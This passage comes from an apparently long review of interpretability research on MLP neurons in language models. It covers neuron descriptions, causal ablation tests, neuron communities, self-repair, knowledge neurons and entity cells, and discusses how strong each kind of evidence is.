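However, the features for word pairs correspond to something that occurs in text and that no single neuron picks out. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. The finding about random starting points also does not hold for every kind of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved far from their starting points, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a substantial number of other features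 in such transcoders recur across seeds, but they have not yet characterised these features.

Better transcoders may not resolve the question, because a transcoder learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs. Two layers that compute the same function with different neurons would provide identical training data. The sparse layer and its dense imitation compute nearly the same function, so a transcoder trained on the dense layer would probably find many of the sparse layer's units, even though the dense layer has only an eighth as many neurons. Whether those units would count as components of the dense layer depends on whether interventions on them correctly predict how that layer behaves.

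## How is a role established once a component has been found?

A role is a claim about when a component is active and how that activity affects the model's predictions. Researchers support such claims with six kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest. The first three come from observing the model or reading its weights, and the last three come from intervening in it.

| Evidence | What researchers check | What it leaves open |
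|---|---|---|
| Activating inputs | Which texts activate the component most | Whether weaker activations fit the same pattern |
| Output weights | Which tokens the value vector promotes | Whether later layers keep, use or cancel the contribution |
| Description | Whether a written description predicts activations on new text | Whether the activity affects the output at all |
| Necessity | Whether removing the component changes behaviour | Whether it supplies the content or only enables other parts |
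| Sufficiency | Whether behaviour survives when only the component remains | How much the parts left running contribute |
| Predicted change | Whether a new activation value produces the predicted new behaviour | Whether the result extends to other tasks, and where the content came from |

The ranking assumes that each test is well designed. A demanding test of a description can be more informative than an ablation without a control.

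### What activates a component and what it writes

The quickest way to form a hypothesis about a component is to read the texts that activate it most, but people find patterns in such lists very easily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 control experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on single coordinates of the final-layer embeddings of BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest on each coordinate and found a common pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets selected by random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. The sentences in a selected set evidently did resemble one another, but since random directions produced patterns just as often, the resemblance was not evidence that a coordinate was a meaningful unit. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different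 collection of text. MLP neurons may be better units than embedding coordinates, but a convincing list of examples cannot show that they are.

Vocabulary projection describes the component's output. Multiplying the projection by the activation gives the component's direct effect on a token, which is the amount the component itself adds to the token's logit (its score before the model computes probabilities). This excludes any influence the component has through later layers.

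Later layers may also cancel what a component writes. *The Hydra Effect* examined a model with 7 billion parameters and found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the most likely token after earlier layers have raised it, which researchers call erasure. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a broader pattern in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. The vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, counting attention and MLP together, had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such opposition, and the pattern was absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models. In the affected families, a vocabulary projection may therefore list tokens whose scores the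 next layer partly brings back down.

### Does a description predict new activations?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of these neurons.

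Each neuron's description was tested on generated sentences containing words or phrases that fit it, and on other text from a large corpus that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the cases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons activated. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week failed to activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions' original scores did not predict how well they did on these tests (the correlation was −0.1), but those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

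The original scores were so high because GPT-4 was tested on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half the cases it covers, but this lowers the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. The new test also counted every activation above zero, however weak, whereas a high score on the original test mainly shows that a description fits the strongest activations.

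Some newer tests have similar gaps. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn shared features for several layers or models. It checks each description by having a language model distinguish 10 top-activating examples from 15 random ones, so it hardly tests moderate activations. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model writes new test sentences, by default 40 that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. It is instructed to make the first group literal instances of the description and the second group unrelated to it. A neuron that responds to every year could therefore pass with the description "year 2000 and 2001", because no test sentence would mention 1999.

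Polysemantic neurons need more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods that describe a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) clusters a feature's activating sentences and describes each cluster separately, although it still takes the sentences from the top of the activation range. The PRISM paper also notes that how reliably one language model can predict another's activations is unclear. A low score for a description may therefore reflect a poor predictor instead of a poor description.

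All these descriptions concern the inputs that activate a component. Descriptions of its effect on the output are harder to check. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of human ratings of neuron descriptions in vision models, notes that rigorous tests of descriptions of output effects will require different methods.

Even a perfect description of the inputs that activate a neuron would show only that its activity carries some information, which the model may never use. For instance, the activity of neuron N2123 in GPT-2 Small predicts the model's behaviour but does not cause it.

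### Finding neuron communities

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, assign roles mainly through interventions. They first looked for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, then asked what each group does, whereas most studies begin with a task and look for the neurons behind it. The prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

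For each prompt $x$, they estimated how much neuron $i$ influenced the model's top prediction $\hat{y}$ at the final token:

$$s_i(x)=\left|\,a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial a_i}\,\right|$$

The score is high when the neuron is strongly active and the prediction is sensitive to it. The score was checked on four kinds of arithmetic question for which Feucht and colleagues had already identified the relevant neurons in layer 18. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of those neurons, depending on the kind of question.

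A co-occurrence graph was built from the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, with one node per neuron. An edge joins two neurons if they both score highly on at least five of the same prompts and this count is at least eight standard deviations above what their individual frequencies would predict. Correcting for individual frequencies matters because two neurons that are influential on many prompts will often appear together even if they are unrelated.

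The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong connections to one another. A resolution setting determines how finely it divides the graph. Since no single setting suited every behaviour, Shilov and colleagues used six and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues removed 17 neurons from the communities and treated them separately. These neurons, which they call "always on", were among the highest-scoring on more than 20% of prompts. They contribute to too many predictions to be specific to one behaviour.

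### Testing necessity and sufficiency

A community became a candidate explanation only through tests on another ten million prompts. For a community and a set of layers in which it has neurons, Shilov and colleagues set different neurons to zero at the final token and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction:

| Test | MLP neurons removed in the chosen layers | MLP neurons kept in those layers | KL divergence required |
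|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | All others | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All others | The community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | The always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the original model is certain of the next token, a KL divergence at the 0.7 threshold (using natural logarithms) means that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 50%. At the 0.2 threshold, the probability is about 82%.

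The layer necessity test rules out prompts on which the chosen layers hardly affect the prediction, since any small group of neurons would appear sufficient there. A community counts as an explanation for a prompt only if it passes all three tests in the same layers. Attention and all other MLP layers run normally during the tests, so a sufficient community explains only what the chosen MLP layers contribute.

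One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in the article "an". To find out whether it also covers most uses of "an", Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article, regardless of whether the community had passed on them. They tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14:

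| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep the six and the four always-on neurons, remove the rest | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The last intervention removes more than 86,000 neurons. Removing six random neurons as a control left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the community changed the model's top prediction for the prompt "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The community matters less in set expressions, such as "to give you an example", where the rest of the sentence determines the next word.

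Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost every neuron in their layers. The other neurons apparently promote different continuations, and the six normally outweigh them. The damage in a necessity test is therefore partly caused by the neurons that remain.

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, removing everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. The mean KL divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. It was 0.68 with only the layer 14 neuron, and adding the layer 5 neuron lowered it to 0.07. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including the one in layer 14, made almost no difference. They call this "redundant voting" because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

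Ablating only the layer 14 neuron would have suggested that it has no role, although keeping only this neuron would have shown that it produces most of the effect. This strengthens the suspicion that a neuron may still have a role when ablating it alone has no effect, as in the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues. Redundancy varies, however. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

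### How much behaviour do communities explain?

At least one community passed all three tests in one or more layers on 10.3% of held-out prompts. A single community passed in at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Many communities have far fewer neurons than the limit of 128, and those with at most 16 covered about 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

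Some of this coverage is due to chance, since each community had many opportunities to pass in different combinations of layers. To estimate how much, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, preserving each community's size and layers and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. In a smaller experiment with about 850,000 test prompts, the first 10,000 shuffled communities covered 2.9%, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together, but a substantial part does not.

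In the same experiment, ranking neurons by activation alone produced communities that covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. This is direct evidence that strong activation is a poor guide to causal importance.

The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. For example, Leiden places each neuron in only one community at a given resolution, even if it takes part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues therefore say that their coverage is not an upper limit on how much behaviour small groups of neurons could explain.

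A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of them and suppression of particular tokens for 19.5%. Only 2.9% concerned grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Retrieval and computation made up 3.7% of the communities and 2.9% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and treat them only as an illustration of possible functions. The causal tests show that a community matters on certain prompts, but its function is still inferred from reading examples.

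### Changing behaviour in a predicted direction

An ablation can disrupt a behaviour in many ways, so it provides limited evidence that a component has a specific role. A stricter test changes the component's activation and checks whether the model gives the new answer that the proposed role predicts. Huang and colleagues do this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, that is evidence against the proposed role.

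One study tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons on tasks that involve numbers, verb tenses, time expressions and locations. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept involved, replaced the activations of the top-ranked ones and counted how often the model gave the expected answer. On most tasks, these neurons did no better than randomly chosen ones. Only those described as responding to numbers did better, and even they did much worse than neurons selected because their activations correlated with the concept.

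The correlated neurons had effects only in large numbers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, and no single neuron changed the answer on any task. Replacing all the neurons in a layer was much more successful, especially in the first layer. But replacing everything the first MLP layer computes about a token is close to replacing the token itself, so this result is weak evidence for the role of any particular neuron.

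The results for the "an" community look more favourable to small groups of neurons, but the two studies are hard to compare. Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated influence and then worked out their function, while Huang and colleagues began with descriptions of the inputs. They also studied different behaviours in different models. More importantly, the "an" community has been tested only by removing neurons. To test for a predicted change, one could copy the six activations from a prompt ending in "an" into one ending in "a" and check whether words beginning with a vowel become more likely.

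### Zero-ablation and unusual states

Setting neurons to zero can put the model in a state that no input would produce, where its behaviour may be erratic. Damage from this unnatural state makes the community necessity tests easier to pass, because they require a large change in the prediction. It makes the sufficiency test harder to pass, because the prediction has to stay the same with thousands of neurons missing. The value of 0.053 for the "an" community is therefore more convincing than the value of 4.99. The control with six random neurons is only partly reassuring, since most random neurons are probably close to inactive on a given prompt.

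Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that zero-ablation can distort results even when no later layer reacts. They studied attention heads, but the mechanism applies to anything that writes to the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the contributions that remain grow:

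$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 to it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds 0.29 to the remaining 14.5.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Zero-ablating the head produced this amplification on all of those tokens, while replacing its output with its output from unrelated text did so on 91%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it, so a researcher could easily conclude that the head was harmful. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero-ablation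 or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

### Self-repair after ablation

Ablating one component can also change what other components do. *The Hydra Effect* measured this on 1,209 factual prompts. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top prediction, and late MLP layers suppressed that prediction less. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed such behaviour to dropout.

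Erasure can make a component look less important than its direct effect suggests, even when nothing takes over its function after it is removed. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the early component, the subtraction disappears too, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of this response to individual neurons in the final MLP layer. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they ablated one attention head and examined the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. In more than 40% of these cases, the neuron that responded most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect. However, the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. After a similar ablation in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

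These neurons are also a problem for the weaker kinds of evidence. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that an erasing neuron may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because it responds to the model's developing prediction. The texts that activate it might share nothing except that the model was about to predict a certain token.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many models and on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They argue that ablation can still identify the most important components, because a few matter far more than the rest, though it may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. Most of this evidence comes from ablating attention, so it is less clear how strongly models compensate for missing MLP neurons. The redundancy in the "an" community could arise without any compensation, if the remaining neurons were already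 active and their combined effect was enough.

### Influence is not storage

A component can pass the causal tests without storing the information that the model needs. The copying community found by Shilov and colleagues is an example. One prompt describes malware that disguises itself as a file called Delta.exe, and the model then repeats "Delta" with near certainty. Without seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, it predicts "location" instead. The neurons are necessary for the answer, and they are sufficient within their own layers. But the model takes the filename from the prompt, so the filename can't be stored in the neurons' weights.

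For a fact learned in training, the three community tests can't distinguish a store from a bottleneck. This limitation may also help explain why tracing and editing can point to different layers. The community results provide especially little evidence about stored facts because Shilov and colleagues examined only the final token of each prompt. Their search would miss Sanderson's "basketball" neuron, which acts at the token "Jordan", unless the prompt ended with that name.

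## Do individual neurons store facts?

The strongest version of the storage account is that a particular neuron holds a particular fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. In support of this, researchers have offered experiments showing that a neuron responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, and others showing that it promotes certain tokens when active. To hold a fact, a neuron would also have to link one subject to one answer. A neuron that responds to any sentence about capitals and promotes city names does not do this, because it would promote Rome as much as Ottawa.

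### Neurons respond to patterns

Geva and colleagues tested their key-value description on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and the whole sentence. Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that most activated each neuron and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

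Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer, fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial. For example, the prefixes for one neuron in layer 1 all ended in the word "substitutes". Patterns based on topic or meaning became more common from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in layer 16, for instance, responded to passages about television shows. In another test, which used 1,600 neurons and no annotators, deleting the last token of a prefix generally changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token mattered less in the upper layers, where the neurons depended less on the exact wording.

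The annotation study's threshold of three prefixes rests on the argument that randomly chosen sentences would rarely share a pattern. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, annotators also found patterns in most sets of sentences selected by random directions. The annotation study therefore shows that the texts that strongly activate a neuron are similar, but not that neurons differ from random directions in this respect. It also covers only the strongest activations.

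### Neurons promote tokens

If a neuron stored what usually follows its pattern, its value vector should promote the right next word. Geva and colleagues projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and compared the token it promoted most with the word that followed the neuron's most activating prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% for a random token, but the top token of most upper-layer neurons still differed from the next word.

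Matches were more common among the 100 value vectors that favoured a single token most strongly. For 46 of them, at least one of the 50 prefixes that most activated the neuron continued with that token. One neuron promoted "part" after phrases such as "owing in large", and another promoted "each" after "when bees and wasps resemble". The paper's six examples are all phrases or topics like these, and none links a named subject to an answer.

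Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at more than the top token. Adding one neuron's output $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream $x$ changes the probability of a token $w$ as follows:

$$p(w\mid x+a_i v_i)\;\propto\;\exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp\big(a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)\big)$$

Here $e_w$ is the token's row in the output embedding matrix. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so each neuron's ranking of the vocabulary is fixed, and its activation $a_i$ determines how strongly that ranking affects the output for a given input. A score $a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ of 1 makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens with a score of zero.

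Annotators examined the top 30 tokens for each of 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model and 120 in GPT-2, looking for concepts that at least four tokens shared. One list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". This time the researchers included random vectors as a control. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens fitted a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The annotators worked without context and often saw rare words or fragments, so they probably missed some concepts.

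An intervention gives stronger evidence that neurons promote tokens. The researchers chose ten neurons in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons chosen with an automatic toxicity scorer lowered the share only to 52.7%. The hand-picked neurons evidently push the model towards a kind of vocabulary whatever the prompt is about, rather than retrieving one fact for one subject.

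### Predictions combine many neurons

Even a neuron that promotes the right answer rarely determines its layer's output. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of inputs, no neuron in the layer had the same top token as the layer as a whole. When a neuron did match its layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may hold very common patterns, while other predictions need a combination of neurons.

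They also guessed in the earlier paper that MLP layers might work by vetoing the leading candidate. The 2022 measurements supported a different explanation. The researchers took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer and recorded their scores for two kinds of token, with these averages in a 24-layer GPT-2:

| What happened to the token | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
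|---|---|---|---|
| It became the top candidate and stayed there | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| It lost its place as top candidate | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The tokens that lost their place had a mean score near zero, so these neurons did not push them down overall, and other tokens overtook them. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading candidate's score. This gradual addition is compatible with stored facts, but it means that a prediction's content is usually spread over many value vectors. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of value vectors may also carry meanings that no single one has.

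### The search for knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind specific facts. They used BERT, which fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin, and hid the answer in a sentence like "The capital of Ireland is ___". For every MLP neuron at the position of the hidden word, they computed an attribution score by integrated gradients:

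$$\mathrm{Attr}(i)=a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

$P(\alpha a_i)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal value $a_i$. The integral adds up the effect of raising the activation from zero to normal. The researchers approximated it with 20 steps. If only this neuron varies, as in the formula, the integral equals $P(a_i)-P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would drop if the neuron were set to zero. For example, if the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.08.

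A high score could also reflect grammar or the wording of one sentence. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine paraphrases of each relation. For each paraphrase, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then kept only those selected for a large enough share of the paraphrases. This share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore results largely from this procedure and does not measure how compactly BERT stores facts.

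For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the activation itself as the score:

| | Neurons ranked by attribution | Neurons ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
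| Change in the answer's probability with the activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so removing the neurons would on average lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. Attribution finds influential neurons that activation misses. But attribution selects neurons for almost the same effect that the suppression test measures, which makes the contrast less surprising. Two facts with the same relation share more than one neuron on average, so some of these neurons probably respond to the relation, such as being a capital, rather than to a particular country.

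The paraphrase filter has a more serious gap. All the paraphrases of a fact share a subject and an answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" for any reason would pass. Dai and colleagues provide some evidence that the neurons don't merely promote the answer. In web texts containing both the subject and the answer, the neurons for "Ireland, capital, Dublin" responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital, but hardly at all to one that recommended "Dublin experience" to visitors. The paper shows this for three facts. Its large-scale comparison is less informative because the control texts had a random word hidden in place of the answer, and a neuron that merely promoted the answer would also have been less active on those texts. A better control would suppress the neurons on sentences where "Dublin" is correct for another reason, for instance as someone's birthplace.

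Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of the neurons selected for a fact, then added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never when they edited random neurons. This confirms that the selected neurons are active on the right prompts and can affect the answer. But the edit supplies the new answer, so its success doesn't show that the value vectors contained the old one. They present the editing experiments as a proof of concept.

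### The same search finds grammar neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the incorrect "Carl cures that horses". If the method works equally well on grammar, finding a few influential neurons is not specific to facts.

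In BERT, the search selected the same neuron in layer 9 (counting from zero) for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. It selected another neuron, in layer 10, for most combinations with "this" or "that". It selected neither neuron for words of the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words became less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words they had not used in the search, including "two", "both" and "several".

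By the method's own criteria, the neurons for grammar are as localised as those for facts. The search keeps only neurons identified for a minimum share of prompts. To leave two to five neurons, it needed a minimum of between 62% and 78% for six grammar datasets, and between 52% and 81% for six factual relations. Both kinds of neuron were also concentrated in the top layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that one mechanism may handle both facts and grammar.

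The method may also select generally influential neurons. In GPT-2, Niu and colleagues used it to search for neurons involved in masculine agreement, as in "himself", and it selected five. *Darkness Visible* used it on 20 factual prompts, and it selected eight last-layer neurons for nearly all of them. Three of these eight are also among Niu and colleagues' five. When *Darkness Visible* set the top 20 neurons to zero, the correct answer's probability rose by 8 percentage points on average.

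Removing the plural or singular neuron had little effect on BERT's choices. In the dataset with the largest drop of the four reported, the model still chose the correct form in 94.8% of sentences, down from 100%. Facts were not much easier to change. Niu and colleagues cite a separate evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They infer that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

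They also argue that the plural neuron follows word frequencies and not a grammatical rule, because suppressing it made "scattered" less likely even though "scattered rioting" is correct English. This argument is weaker than the one from effect size. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so even a neuron that represented plural number perfectly should make the word more likely in a model trained to predict text.

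### When does an association count as knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They expect a model that stores knowledge of a fact to apply it in reverse and recognise it in other words. They tested this with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes an MLP weight matrix to replace a fact. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as Canada's capital, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

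A defender of the storage account could accept both results. A key-value store only retrieves values from keys, so if the weights held "Canada → Rome", we would expect the model to fail on the reversed sentence. The toothache example is harder to dismiss, because the edited association evidently depends on a particular word. But this evidence concerns what an edit writes into the weights, and associations learned in training may depend less on wording.

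Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Geva and colleagues claimed only that values tend to encode what follows a pattern, which is close to what Niu and colleagues call a token expression pattern. The claim about facts comes from the later work on BERT, and the main objection to it is that the effects are small. Dai and colleagues anticipated the reply that researchers need to manipulate more neurons when a relation's neurons are spread more widely. Shilov and colleagues found redundancy in the "an" community, which shows that removing one neuron can have little effect even if that neuron plays a substantial role. But this reply is inconsistent with the claim that a single neuron, or even four or five, holds a fact.

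*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) similarly argues that models often hold more facts than they have neurons, so a neuron must help store several facts, and a fact may be spread over many neurons that each contribute little. It therefore recommends analyzing learned features instead of neurons. Researchers still use Dai and colleagues' method, however. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias and strengthens them to reduce biased answers. This only requires the neurons to influence the output in a useful way, wherever the model stores the information.

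### Neurons for relations

In BERT, facts with the same relation shared neurons. Similar neurons exist in decoder models, which predict text from left to right as current chatbots do. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) studied 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It looked for neurons whose activity tracked a relation regardless of the subject, and then deactivated them. Deactivating more neurons made the model fail on more facts, and some facts withstood the loss of more neurons than others.

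Some of the neurons belonged to several relations, and removing one relation's neurons could improve the model's answers on others. These results are more consistent with neurons helping to answer a type of question than with each neuron storing one answer. If a neuron stored only the capital of Canada, removing it should not change the model's answer for the capital of France.

### Neurons for entities

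The strongest recent defence of single neurons concerns people and places instead of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that each respond to one person, place or organisation. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person. While Dai and colleagues had paraphrased a single fact, Yona and colleagues kept the entity and varied the topic, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked neurons by

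$$S_i=\frac{(\text{mean of } z_i)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_i+\epsilon}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the name, measured in standard deviations from its average on 399 unrelated prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if its activation on the name is unusual and stays about the same from one prompt to the next. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top-ranked neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers.

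The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a negative number to test whether the model depends on them. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's score on facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. But multiplying by −3 is harsher than removing the neuron, because the neuron then subtracts three times what it normally adds. The model could therefore fail this test even if it could recall the facts with the neuron removed.

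They then tried to supply an entity through its neuron alone. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave that position the average internal vector of many entities. They then set one neuron to a scaled version of its value for the intended entity. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions:

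| What the researchers added at "X" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The average entity vector | 1.8% |
| The average vector and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The average vector and the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

This is much more specific than suppressing knowledge neurons in BERT, since one neuron made the model answer about a person the prompt didn't mention. Using five neurons instead of one worked for only one more entity. The success rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of nine scaling factors, from 1 to 200, separately for each entity. They acknowledge this and recommend a fixed factor for future tests.

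An entity's top neuron usually stayed the same when Obama's name was misspelled or when Paris was named in several languages, which suggests that the neuron responds to the entity and not to one string of letters. In the published list of neurons, however, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, which passed the suppression test for both. Since the search uses activations at the last token of a name, this neuron may respond to the word "Madrid" and not to either entity. The search can also be unstable because it used as few as two prompts per entity, and two activations may be similar by chance.

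The results do not yet establish a general mechanism. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly the same neurons, but the causal evidence was weaker in Qwen3-8B and much less consistent in the models from other families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the difference.

### An entity neuron is not a fact

Yona and colleagues describe an entity cell as an access point that leads the model to a representation of the entity, from which later components can extract facts, much as in model B from the first section. They don't claim that the cell itself contains those facts. A value vector could in principle contain several facts about an entity at once, and the experiment can't rule this out because it used only two questions per entity.

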